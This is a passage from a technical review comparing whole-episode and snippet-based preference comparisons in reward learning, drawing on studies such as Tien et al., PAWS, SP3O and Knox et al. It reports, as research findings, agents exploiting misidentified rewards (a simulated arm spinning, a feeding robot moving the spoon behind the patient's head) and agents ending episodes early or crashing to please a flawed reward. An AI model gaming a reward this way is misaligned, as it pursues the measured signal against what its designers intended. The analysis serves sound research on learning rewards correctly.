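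The test also provides little evidence about long-range memory. SPLASH's reward network assigns a reward to one state at a time, and each state already contains both teams' captures, so the network could follow the score from these two inputs alone. *SPLASH!* describes a plan to add the history of the game to the state.

#### No policy trained on the reward

The policy that played the games was trained to copy people, and nobody trained an agent on the learned reward. In simulation, the copied policy won 99 of 100 games against a hand-written opponent. A policy that copied low-level steering instead of high-level commands won only 2. This is good evidence for recording demonstrations as high-level commands, but it doesn't test the learned reward.

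The tests with real boats on the Charles River in Boston also didn't use the learned reward. The boats used the copied policy, which won one game, lost one and drew one. *SPLASH!* presents these games as support for the claim that its method can learn accurate rewards for tasks of real-world complexity, but it leaves testing the reward with reinforcement learning to future work. Accurate predictions for existing games don't show how well an agent trained on the reward would play.

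### Using full episodes because their lengths vary

Researchers sometimes compare whole episodes for a practical reason. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose a method in which a language model writes reward functions as code and revises them after a person picks the best and worst resulting videos. One of their baselines, PrefPPO, learns a reward network from comparisons, normally between snippets of fixed length. Because episodes in their robot tasks vary in length, they gave PrefPPO pairs of full trajectories instead and turned off the cropping in SURF, another baseline.

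They also tried padding every trajectory with zeros to the maximum length and then cropping snippets, but found this ineffective. They don't explain why, but one likely problem is that many snippets would contain no behaviour. If a robot falls after 50 steps and padding extends the episode to 1,000, only 50 of the 951 possible 50-step snippets contain any real steps. In tasks that end when the robot falls, the length of an episode is also part of its outcome, and snippets of equal length don't show it. Full episodes keep this information, though their unequal lengths cause other errors.

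PrefPPO did poorly with whole episodes. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to run as fast as possible, it scored 1.3 after 15,000 comparisons, no better than after 1,500, while ICPL scored 9.2 with 49. This isn't evidence against using whole episodes, because ICPL's language model starts with a description of the task and the environment's code, whereas PrefPPO has to learn the reward from comparisons alone. Yu and colleagues publish no results for PrefPPO with snippets, so we can't tell from their experiments whether it would have done better with snippets or whole episodes.

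## What whole-episode comparisons cost

A judge who compares two whole episodes gives one answer, which contains at most one bit of information no matter how long the episodes are. Suppose the judge has time to watch 100,000 steps. They can make 50 comparisons between episodes of 1,000 steps, or 1,000 comparisons between snippets of 50 steps. The episode comparisons yield at most 50 bits and the snippet comparisons at most 1,000.

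An answer gives less than one bit of information if the reward model could already predict it. For example, if the model correctly gives one side a 95% chance of being preferred, the answer adds about 0.29 bits on average. Snippets have an information advantage only when the judge compares them directly, because cropping them from ranked episodes adds no answers.

### Different rewards with the same totals

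The reward model has to give every step a value, but labels on whole episodes constrain only the sum of those values over each episode. Suppose a robot has to press a button and then stand clear so that a door can open. In every recorded episode, the robot stands clear after each press, so the number of presses equals the number of openings. One reward function gives 1 point only for each press, and another gives 1 point only for each opening. Both give an episode with three presses 3 points. Their totals match for every other recorded episode too, so comparing these episodes can't distinguish the two functions.

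The two functions therefore rank all the recorded episodes identically and give the same probability for each comparison's outcome. No number of comparisons between such episodes can distinguish the two functions. But they could produce very different policies. An agent rewarded for presses could stand in the doorway and press the button a hundred times.

Comparing snippets directly can distinguish the two functions. Some snippets end between a press and the opening that follows, and others begin there. A judge who cares about the door will prefer a snippet that contains only an opening to one that contains only a press, but the press-counting reward predicts the opposite. Cropping with inherited labels doesn't help, because presses and openings are equally common in every episode, so the log ratio derived earlier is the same for both.

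The ambiguity is usually much larger than this. Take 12 episodes that visit 1,000 distinct states, each state with its own unknown reward. Comparisons between these episodes depend on just 11 independent differences between totals. That leaves at least 989 independent ways to change the rewards without changing any predicted probability. A neural network has less freedom, because it tends to give similar states similar rewards. The rewards it learns are often sensible as a result, but the labels don't guarantee this.

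### When better episodes last longer

When episodes differ in length, the reward model can easily fit the labels without learning anything about behaviour. Suppose the better episodes last 400 steps and the worse ones 200. A constant reward of 0.05 per step gives them totals of 20 and 10. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between the totals is the log-odds that the longer episode is preferred. Log-odds of 10 correspond to a probability of 99.995%, so the loss is almost zero.

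Training is likely to find this solution early. When training starts with a reward of zero everywhere, the gradient with respect to the constant has a magnitude of 0.5 × 200 = 100. The gradient for a useful feature that appears in five more steps of the better episode has a magnitude of only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. By the time the constant reaches 0.05, both gradients have shrunk by a factor of about 11,000, so little gradient remains for learning the useful feature.

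Equal-length snippets rule this out because the constant adds the same total to both, so it predicts 50% for every pair. Whole episodes of a fixed length, like the 1,000-step runs used for T-REX's robots, rule it out for the same reason.

The harm from this trap depends on the task. A positive constant can keep a robot upright, but it won't make the robot run. In a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, the better episodes are often the shorter ones, so a negative constant fits the labels. An agent trained on that reward scores highest by ending the episode as soon as possible, so it may learn to crash if crashing also ends the episode.

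Comparing snippets leaves the constant undetermined, so the agent may still gain by prolonging the episode or ending it early. Dividing each episode's total by its length also cancels the constant during reward learning. But a robot that runs well for 50 steps and falls would then score the same as one that runs equally well for 1,000.

### Accurate rewards that produced failed policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how much can go wrong even with many whole-episode comparisons. They generated up to 324 trajectories per task by adding random actions to an expert policy. A program compared every pair by true return, which gave up to 52,326 labels per task. The test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

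In Reacher, a simulated arm moves its tip to a target. In the other two tasks, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true reward, with results averaged over three runs.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
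| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so the reinforcement learning did not cause the failures. The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. High-speed states had slightly higher true rewards in the training data, so the network had learned a small bonus for speed, which added up to a large reward for spinning. In Feeding, the network had learned to reward the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which favoured moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

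Held-out accuracy was a poor guide to how well the resulting policy would perform. In experiments with imperfect labels, some reward models that reached 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to worse policies than models that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%. More comparisons helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In itch scratching, success rose only from 0% to 1%.

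#### Were whole episodes the cause?

Tien and colleagues trained only on whole trajectories, as their appendix confirms, and the appendix contains no test with snippets, so the experiments can't show that snippets would have done better. Snippets probably wouldn't have fixed the Feeding error, because a judge can't correct behaviour that doesn't appear in the comparisons. Few of the recorded trajectories put the spoon behind the patient's head, and cropping them wouldn't have added any.

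Itch scratching looks more like a failure of credit assignment. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network's inputs included all the measurements needed to detect this, but performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch. They suspect that the network tends to learn simple correlations that persist throughout a trajectory. Such correlations have a large effect when rewards are summed over whole episodes, since a bonus of 0.01 on each of 200 steps counts as much as a bonus of 2 on a single step.

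Whole trajectories also worked in some cases. In a separate Feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included everything that affected the true reward, and 4% of the time when they left out the food. On HalfCheetah, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one with at least 7,140 comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

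Collecting new comparisons during training is the usual remedy for behaviour missing from the data. In a preliminary test, the researchers added ten trajectories from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds and compared them with the old ones and with each other. The policies still performed poorly, even though test error stayed very low. These comparisons were again between whole trajectories, so the test doesn't show whether comparing short clips of the new behaviour would have fixed the reward.

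### Training on sums but using single steps

A reward model is trained on sums of rewards but then used to score single steps. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that credit assignment is harmful because of this mismatch, more than because of the lack of detailed labels. A network can rank snippets well even when its values for individual steps are largely arbitrary. Their method avoids using those values one at a time.

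PAWS learns an advantage function instead of a reward. An action's advantage is its expected return minus the expected return of a reference policy from the same state. If the reference is the best possible policy, the sum of the advantages over a snippet is the negative of the snippet's regret. PAWS fits the advantages to comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, with summed advantage in place of summed reward.

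It then trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, giving some more weight than others. Every action in a snippet gets the weight

exp(A/λ),

where A is the snippet's total advantage and λ controls how strongly the policy favours the best snippets. The usual alternative weights each action by its own advantage. Suppose λ is 1 and a three-step snippet has a total advantage of 3. The network might have learned the values 3, 0 and 0, or 1, 1 and 1, since both fit the label equally well. PAWS gives all three actions a weight of about 20 in either case. Weighting by single steps gives 20, 1 and 1 with the first set of values and 2.7 each with the other.

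#### Results on robot arms

The main experiments used 64-step snippets from ten simulated robot-arm tasks. The researchers trained policies both ways from the same kind of advantage function, using either a simple network that scores each step separately or a Transformer, which can use the whole snippet. The table gives average success rates.

| Comparisons | Advantage network | Weights from whole snippets | Weights from single steps |
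|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Simple | 51% | 40% |
| 50 | Transformer | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | Simple | 78% | 67% |
| 500 | Transformer | 78% | 63% |

A further test varied the length of the snippets. Performance with single-step weights fell steeply as the length grew from 1 to about 16 steps and then stayed low, while performance with snippet weights changed much less. The test used fewer comparisons for longer snippets, to keep the number of training steps about equal, but this affected both methods. The steeper fall with single-step weights therefore supports the claim that the damage comes from using single-step values.

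Taranovic and colleagues also trained one advantage function on 64-step snippets and then shortened only the pieces used to weight the actions. The success rate fell from 78.2% at 64 steps to 75.8% at 32, 69.9% at 16 and 64.3% at 8. This is good evidence of the mismatch because the comparisons were the same in every case.

The labels in these experiments came from an expert policy. In a small test, ten volunteers each made 50 comparisons on two tasks. The better version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time at opening a door, against 77% for the best alternative. At pressing a button, it led by only two percentage points, well within the uncertainty.

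The data also suited the method. Each snippet came from one of four policies of different quality, so its actions tended to be similarly good or bad. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when quality varies from one action to the next. Whole episodes are more likely to mix good and bad stretches, so using one weight per episode would be a serious problem. The policy would copy the mistakes in a good episode along with everything else. Taranovic and colleagues did not test PAWS on whole-episode comparisons or on the tasks where Tien and colleagues' reward models failed.

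### Rating an episode in parts

More frequent feedback should make credit assignment easier, but the gain depends on the kind of feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each episode of H steps into m equal parts, and the learner receives one rating for each part. When m = 1, the single rating covers the whole episode. Each part is rated on its own, so the results don't apply directly to comparisons.

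They measure learning by cumulative regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets than the best policy would have, added up over all training episodes. They analyse two kinds of rating. A binary rating is a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the chance of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the part's summed reward. A sum rating is the part's summed reward plus random noise from each step.

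#### Thumbs up or thumbs down

For binary ratings, the upper bound on regret contains the factor

exp(H × r_max / 2m),

where r_max is the largest size that the reward for one step can have. In their experiments, H was 100 and r_max was 0.5, which gives the following values.

| Parts per episode (m) | Steps per part | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 72 billion |
| 5 | 20 | 148 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 |
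| 20 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 |

Other terms in the bound also depend on m, but the exponential dominates when the parts are long. Du and colleagues prove a lower bound with nearly the same exponential, so no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case.

Whole-episode ratings can hide the difference between two good policies because the logistic function flattens out at large values. Suppose one policy earns 25 points per episode and another earns 24. If the judge rates whole episodes, both get a thumbs up practically every time, and even the worse policy gets a thumbs down only about once in 26 billion episodes. If the judge instead rates each episode in 25 equal parts, each part is worth 1 point for the better policy and 0.96 for the worse. The chances of a thumbs up for each part are then 73.1% and 72.3%, and about 1,000 episodes of each policy would be enough to detect the difference.

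The factor of 72 billion shouldn't be read as a forecast. With these settings, an agent can fall short of the best policy by at most 100 points per episode, or 3 million over the experiment's 30,000 episodes, so a bound above that total guarantees nothing. The simulations do support the general pattern. In a small task with nine states, regret averaged over 20 runs fell rapidly as the number of parts increased.

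#### Numerical scores

With sum ratings, the number of parts, m, makes almost no difference. The bounds depend on m only through a logarithmic term, and regret in the simulations barely changed with m. Dividing an episode into more parts gives the learner more ratings, but each covers fewer steps and so provides less information about the total. Du and colleagues show that these effects roughly cancel, because the learner only needs to estimate the expected total for an episode accurately.

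A single score per episode can therefore be enough to find a good policy, even though it doesn't identify which steps earned the points. The analysis assumes a small number of states whose rewards the learner can estimate separately as it tries different policies. It doesn't cover a neural network trained on a fixed set of episodes.

#### What changes with comparisons

A comparison depends on the difference between two totals, so large totals don't cause the same problem. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge comparing the 25-point episode with the 24-point one has a 73% chance of preferring the better one. About 15 such comparisons would be reasonable evidence that one policy is better. If the judge instead compares matching parts of the episodes, worth 1 and 0.96 points, the chance of preferring the better part is only 51%. Detecting that difference would take about 10,000 comparisons,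 which cover as much behaviour as 400 pairs of whole episodes.

Whole episodes can therefore be better for deciding which of two similar policies earns more. The calculation assumes that a judge can detect a one-point difference equally well whether it is spread over 4 steps or 100, which may not be true of people. It also leaves out the main benefit of comparing parts, which is showing where in the episode the difference arises. Comparisons can still fall on the flat part of the logistic function when the two episodes differ greatly in quality.

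*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends this theory to larger problems, where the learner describes states and actions by a set of features instead of treating each one separately. For binary ratings, it also lets the algorithm choose how many parts to use and where to divide the episode. Both choices can affect learning because they change which features each rating covers and how steep the logistic function is for that rating.

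### A formula for the best snippet length

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) derives an error bound that favours snippets longer than a single step but shorter than a whole episode. The method trains a policy from comparisons without a reward model. In each round, the current policy produces several episodes. The program cuts these into snippets and pairs them at random, and the judge compares each pair many times. If the judge picks snippet A in 36 of 50 comparisons, the program estimates the difference in value as ln(0.72/0.28) ≈ 0.94. It then makes the actions in the better snippets more likely, in proportion to these estimates.

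In Assmus and colleagues' model, the judge values a snippet by its discounted reward plus an estimate of what the policy would go on to earn. A judge would therefore mark down a snippet that ends with the robot losing its balance, even if it falls only after the snippet is over. Christiano and colleagues' contractors, however, were to consider only the clip itself. Assmus and colleagues prove that if the judge's estimates of the future are exact, snippets improve the policy in the same direction as whole trajectories would.

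In practice the estimates contain errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

(1/(1 − γ)) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν.

The symbols mean the following:

- γ is the discount factor per step, a number below 1.
- L is the length of a snippet in steps.
- N is the total number of steps the judge watches before each policy update.
- δ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds the bound.
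- ν is the largest error the judge can make in estimating what follows a snippet.
- log is the natural logarithm.

The first term is sampling error. If the budget is N steps of viewing, as in the experiments, it covers N/(2L) pairs of snippets of length L. The proof averages over that many samples, so longer snippets make the average noisier. The second term is the judge's error about the future. It shrinks as L grows, because the part the judge has to guess is further away and is discounted more.

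The table uses γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, N = 1,000,000 and ν = 10. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so a policy's value is at most 100.

| Snippet length (L) | Sampling error | Judge's error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 6.1 |

The bound is lowest, at about 3.8, for snippets of around 290 steps. But the best length depends heavily on the budget. If N is 10,000, single steps give the lowest bound, 11.9, compared with 60.7 for 1,000 steps. The best length depends just as much on the judge. With ν = 0, single steps are best at any budget, since a judge who knows exactly what will follow needs to see only one action.

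These figures are not enough to choose a snippet length. The bound describes the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller. Its proof also treats the judge's valuation of each snippet as a known number, although the program has to infer differences in value from yes-or-no answers. Finally, the proof assumes that the judge adds up the rewards inside a long snippet without error.

#### Tests on simulated robots

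Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O, using snippets of 5, 20 and 50 steps, with three algorithms that, like SP3O, have no reward model but learn from whole trajectories. Online DPO directly raises the probability of the preferred behaviour, P3O is the method SP3O extends, and ZPG compares a policy with a slightly altered copy of itself. The table shows how the average reward per step changed as episodes got longer, across 100 training runs for each setting.

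| Robot | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Improved | Improved | Steady | Worsened |
| HalfCheetah | Steady | Worsened | Steady | Worsened |
| Swimmer | Improved | Worsened | Worsened | Worsened |

At the longest episode length, at least one version of SP3O beat all three alternatives on every robot. This is encouraging for snippets, but the algorithms differ in more than the length of what they compare. P3O, for example, worsened on only one robot. No version of SP3O used whole episodes, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of length.

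The simulated judge was also unusually well informed. It valued what followed each snippet using the discounted rewards that the policy earned in the rest of the episode, over the same number of steps for both snippets. A comparison of two five-step snippets could therefore reflect hundreds of later steps. The results provide little evidence about a judge who sees only the five steps.

SP3O used 20 times as many answers per update as the two methods that compared 45 pairs of trajectories, although all three used the same number of viewed steps. With 1,000-step episodes, 45 pairs contain 90,000 steps, as many as 900 pairs of 50-step snippets. The program judged each pair 50 times, so SP3O received 45,000 answers per update and each whole-trajectory method received 2,250. Over 100 updates, SP3O used 4.5 million answers. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method is suitable only when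 feedback is easy to obtain, such as when another program provides it.

They tested the effect of length separately on HalfCheetah, with 1,000-step episodes, snippets of 5 to 40 steps and 4,000 training runs. They varied the judge's budget from one-sixteenth to twice that of the main experiment. The best length increased with the budget, as the bound predicts. But the longest snippets covered only 4% of an episode, so the test doesn't show at what length longer snippets would stop helping.

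## How people judge short clips and long videos

The SP3O bound counts a judge's effort only as the number of steps watched. In most of the experiments so far, the judge was a program that adds up rewards without error. People also need time to work out what they are looking at, and they may not judge by adding up rewards.

### How long a comparison takes

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare two clips, each one to two seconds long. When clips were very short, people still needed a while to understand the situation. For longer clips, the time they took grew roughly linearly with clip length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which the growth was roughly linear.

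To see why that is a sensible choice, suppose that a comparison takes 3 seconds for any clip up to one second long, and 2 seconds more for each further second. Cutting a one-second clip down to a single frame saves no time and discards almost all the behaviour. Lengthening it to two seconds reduces the judge's output from 20 answers a minute to 12, which is worthwhile only if each answer improves the reward model enough to make up for the lost answers. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. They don't publish timings for different lengths, so other researchers can't tell from the paper at what length comparisons would start to take longer in their own tasks.

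Whole episodes are well into the range where judging time grows linearly with length. At the speeds in these experiments, a robot episode of 1,000 steps lasts between 25 and 100 seconds, and in that time a person could make roughly 5 to 30 comparisons of clips. Christiano and colleagues report collecting about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's earlier work on whole trajectories, using less than 10 times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

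They also tested the opposite extreme by training on single frames. This did much worse on the simulated robots, and they estimate that matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. The result can't be due to still pictures confusing the judge, because a program generated the 700 labels in this test from the true reward of every frame. A more likely reason is that single frames contain so little behaviour. With clips of 15 to 60 steps, 700 pairs cover between 21,000 and 84,000 steps, compared with 1,400 for 700 pairs of single frames.

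A still picture also hides movement from human judges, and even a 1.7-second clip can be too short to follow. On Q\*bert, an agent trained on 5,500 human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, while one trained on a program's comparisons eventually came close to an agent trained on the true score. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to evaluate, but they had only one training run with human labels, so this is weak evidence. They also told contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about.

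### Clips that look too much alike

Some clips are easy to understand but hard to rank. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *S-EPOA* by judging pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots themselves. They made 60 comparisons for each size of gap between the two clips' true returns. Their answers matched the true order less often as the gap shrank.

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this, since two clips with equal sums each have a 50% chance of being preferred. It matters because many systems don't pick clips at random. PEBBLE, for instance, selects the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. Mu and colleagues show that, if the models' errors are random, disagreement is greatest when the true returns are close. In their approximation, disagreement is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the average predicted probability that the first clip is better. That product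 is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.05 when p = 0.95. PEBBLE therefore tends to show people the pairs they are worst at judging.

S-EPOA first trains the agent, without a reward, to produce clearly different behaviours, called skills. It then favours pairs of clips from skills whose expected returns are far apart, while still giving some weight to disagreement. It outperformed PEBBLE and three other methods on most of the walking and running tasks when the judge made mistakes on close pairs.

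The simulated judge suited S-EPOA, though. It answered at random when the clips came from full trajectories with similar returns, even if the clips themselves differed a lot. S-EPOA selects pairs by the expected return of full trajectories, so it avoids the cases where the judge answers at random.

Longer clips may be easier to tell apart, depending on how they are filmed. If two robots run at 5.0 and 5.1 metres per second, they are 15 centimetres apart after 1.5 seconds and 5 metres apart after 50. A viewer who sees them start side by side would easily pick the faster one in the longer clip. If the camera follows each robot separately, the viewer has to judge speed, and more footage may help much less. Mu and colleagues used only one clip length, so their test doesn't show whether longer clips help.

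### Reward collected or decisions made

So far a wrong answer has meant one that disagrees with the summed reward. That assumes people judge a snippet by its partial return. Knox and colleagues argue that people are closer to judging by regret. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a snippet is

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)],

where V is the return that the best policy would go on to earn from a state. A snippet has zero regret if every action in it is the best available. To predict a preference, Knox and colleagues put the difference in regret into the same logistic function that normally takes the difference in partial return.

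Suppose a delivery van is 10 moves from its destination. It loses 1 point per move and gains 50 for arriving, so the best possible return from here is 40. A coin worth 2 points is three moves away in the opposite direction. Fetching it isn't worthwhile, because the detour adds six moves. One snippet shows the van driving three moves to the coin, and the other shows it driving three moves towards the destination.

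| | Towards the coin | Towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Value at the start | 40 | 40 |
| Value at the end | 37 | 43 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

A judge has an 88% chance of preferring the snippet with the coin under partial return, but a 2% chance under regret. The predictions also differ when snippets contain penalties. Knox and colleagues describe one car that is about to hit a wall and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost points within the snippet, but most people would probably say the second car was driven better.

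#### What people did

Knox and colleagues tested both models on a delivery game played on a 10 by 10 grid. They taught people recruited online how the game works and what each event is worth in dollars, then asked them to compare snippets of three moves. After removing participants who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 answers from 50 of the 143 people.

Regret predicted these answers better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.573, against 0.620 for partial return and 0.693 for guessing. The improvement is small, since these losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of 56%, 54% and 50%. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap might be different for pairs drawn at random.

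A more flexible formula, with a separate weight for each part of regret, reached a loss of 0.548. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the value of the final state had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting state had a weight of −0.53. Under regret, these weights would be 1 and −1, and under partial return, both would be 0. People therefore counted where a snippet led almost as much as the points collected in it, but corrected only about half as much as regret would for where it began. A van that starts close to its destination would get some credit for that, even if it drives no better than the other van.

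The choice of model mattered less once there was enough data. When Knox and colleagues learned reward functions from these answers, both models led to near-optimal policies every time with about 180 answers or more. With 90 or fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. The partial return model always did worse than acting at random when it used only the first batch of answers, so the researchers had to collect extra pairs designed to fix its weaknesses before it could match the regret model.

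### When partial return can't identify the right reward

Those weaknesses can arise even when people follow the model. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels from a judge who follows partial return perfectly can still leave the best policy undetermined. Their proofs cover several cases, and snippet length matters in most of them.

Suppose an agent can leave a building at once with a penalty of 10, or walk two steps to another exit. If each step has a penalty of 4, the total for walking is 8, so walking is better. If each step has a penalty of 6, the total is 12, so the agent should leave at once. A judge who compares single steps by their reward, without error, gives the same answers in both cases, because either step penalty is smaller than 10. Comparing two-step snippets would reveal the difference, but it would fail if the other exit were three steps away and the penalty per step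 were either 3 or 4. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a task for any fixed snippet length.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the judge would wrongly prefer the penalty 0.2% of the time if a step's reward is −4 and 1.8% of the time if it is −6. With enough answers, we can estimate how large the rewards are from these error rates. A judge who follows regret doesn't need to make mistakes, because they prefer the step towards the other exit when walking is best and the immediate exit when it isn't.

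Chance causes a similar problem that longer snippets don't solve. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better on average, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. Whether the prize is 11 or 9, an error-free judge who looks only at the outcome prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. With the usual noise, the judge would prefer the safe result to the win in about one in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and one in 8,000 if it were 9, so learning the difference would take a very large number of answers.

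This also happened in simulation. In one set of ten grid tasks, entering a risky cell ended the episode with a reward of either 1,000 or −50, each equally likely, while a safe cell gave a reward of 50. With 3,000 labels per task, partial return led to near-optimal behaviour in none of the tasks, while regret did so in all ten.

Comparing one-step snippets by reward also can't reveal an unknown discount factor, because discounting has no effect on the reward of a single step. The discount factor can still change what the agent should do. An agent that can have 10 points now or 12 points two steps later should wait if the discount factor is 0.95, since 12 × 0.95² ≈ 10.8, but not if it is 0.9. This limitation is less of a problem if the designer chooses the discount factor in advance.

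The remaining problem is that adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between snippets of equal length, but it can change which policy is best when episodes can end early. Knox and colleagues solve this by setting the reward after an episode ends to zero and including snippets that run past the end. A snippet with two real steps and one empty one then provides information about the value of an ordinary step. This works only if the judge also thinks that nothing of value happens after the end. Without such snippets, the partial return model did much worse on both human and simulated labels.

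Regret avoids all of these problems in theory. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of every possible pair and a judge who can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour. The second assumption is hard to meet, especially in tasks that people give to a machine because they don't know the best way to do them.

### Snippets of 1 to 20 steps

Knox and colleagues also varied the snippet length directly, using randomly generated delivery grids. They created snippets of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 steps by choosing a starting position and every action at random. A program labelled pairs of snippets by partial return or by regret, and the researchers then learned a reward using the same model that had produced the labels. They used datasets of 3 to 3,000 comparisons, with labels that were either error-free or as noisy as the logistic formula implies. They measured the share of grids in which the learned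 reward led to near-optimal behaviour. The paper gives the number of grids as 30 in its text but 100 in its plot captions.

For each dataset size, they ranked five of the lengths (1, 2, 3, 10 and 20) by performance and calculated Kendall's τ between this ranking and the lengths. τ is 1 if every increase in length improved performance and 0 if there was no overall trend. They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the seven values of τ, one per dataset size, differed from zero.

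| How the program judged | Labels | Average τ | p-value | Effect of longer snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Error-free | 0.80 | 0.016 | Large improvement |
| Partial return | Noisy | 0.51 | 0.016 | Some improvement |
| Regret | Error-free | 0.25 | 0.219 | No clear effect |
| Regret | Noisy | 0.47 | 0.016 | Very small improvement |

The p-values are less informative than they look. With seven values of τ, 0.016 is the smallest p-value that this kind of two-sided test can give, and it means only that τ was positive at every dataset size. The seven values also come from the same set of grids, so they aren't independent. The size of the improvement in the plots is better evidence, and only partial return improved much with longer snippets.

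This pattern fits the earlier examples. A judge who follows regret takes the future into account and can tell from even a single step whether the agent is heading the right way, while a judge who follows partial return sees the benefit of a good step only if the snippet is long enough to include that benefit. With error-free labels, regret did better at most lengths up to 10 steps, but at 20 steps the two performed about equally well, with partial return sometimes slightly ahead. The largest grids are only 10 by 15 cells, so no direct route is longer than 23 moves, and 20 steps could cover most of an episode.

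The experiment compares snippet lengths at equal numbers of answers, not equal viewing time. A dataset of 20-step snippets shows 20 times as much behaviour as a dataset of single steps, and a human judge would need longer to watch it. The improvement therefore agrees with Christiano and colleagues' finding that longer clips help more per clip, but it can't show which length makes the best use of a person's time. The experiment also can't show how well people judge 20-step snippets, because all its labels were synthetic. The human answers in this work all concern three-step snippets.

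In a separate test on three-step snippets, the researchers generated labels with either the partial return model or the regret model, then learned from them with the same model or the other one. Using the same model for both worked best. When the models differed, learning with partial return from regret-based labels worked better than the reverse, which is reassuring for systems that assume partial return when people judge by something closer to regret.

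### An argument for comparing whole episodes

If people care about where a snippet leads, one solution is to show them everything up to the end. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use full trajectories for this reason. Their method starts with a human-written reward function and uses comparisons to correct it where an agent exploits its flaws.

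The two ways of judging agree when the van's whole trips are compared. After fetching the coin, the van needs 13 moves to reach its destination and finishes with a return of 36. If it drives straight there, it finishes with 40. The returns differ by 4, as do the regrets, so both models now give the direct route a 98% chance of being preferred. The differences match because V(start) in the regret formula is the same for both trajectories and V(end) is zero, leaving only the returns to affect the difference in regret.

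Partial return and regret predict the same preference only when both trajectories start in the same state, nothing is left to earn at the end, and actions have predictable results. If one van starts 5 moves from its destination and another starts 20 moves away, and both drive straight there, their returns are 45 and 30. Partial return makes a preference for the first van almost certain, while regret treats the two as equal. A time limit can also make the predictions differ, if the judge sees that one robot is about to fall when the video stops.

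Luck can also separate an episode's return from the quality of its decisions. Someone who wins the lottery gets a high return, even though buying the ticket was a poor decision. A judge who watches the whole episode sees the final outcome but must still choose whether to reward that outcome or the decision that led to it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a program as the judge, and they argue for full trajectories partly because these make the program more realistic. Calculating regret would have taken too much computation in their tasks, which include managing a pandemic and controlling insulin doses. Adding up rewards over short snippets would have been easy, but Knox and colleagues' results suggest that it imitates people poorly. Adding up rewards over full trajectories was easy and more defensible. They think full trajectories make credit assignment harder, and they suspect this caused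 some of the noise in their results. Their argument does not address whether people can watch a long trajectory and judge its return accurately.

### Whole videos ranked by a crowd

In their work on T-REX, Brown and colleagues had crowd workers compare videos of the 12 demonstrations for each Atari game and checked the answers against the true scores. Accuracy ranged from 88.1% in Breakout down to 58.6% in Enduro. The paper's text gives the lowest accuracy as 63%, but its per-game results include the lower Enduro figure.

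The crowd's Enduro labels were 58.6% accurate on at most 66 pairs. Someone guessing at random would do that well about one time in ten, so the labels were hardly distinguishable from guesses. T-REX scored 0.03 with them and 586.8 with the true rankings. The crowd's accuracy was far below the 85% that T-REX tolerated on the Hopper robot.

Breakout may be easier to judge because its missing bricks let a viewer learn most of what matters from the last few seconds. In Enduro, overtaken cars disappear behind the player, so a viewer who can't see the dashboard counter has to keep a rough tally over nearly four minutes of traffic in each of two videos. The demonstrations were also all fairly poor, which makes the differences between them small. This explanation is a guess, since the experiment didn't vary the length of the videos.

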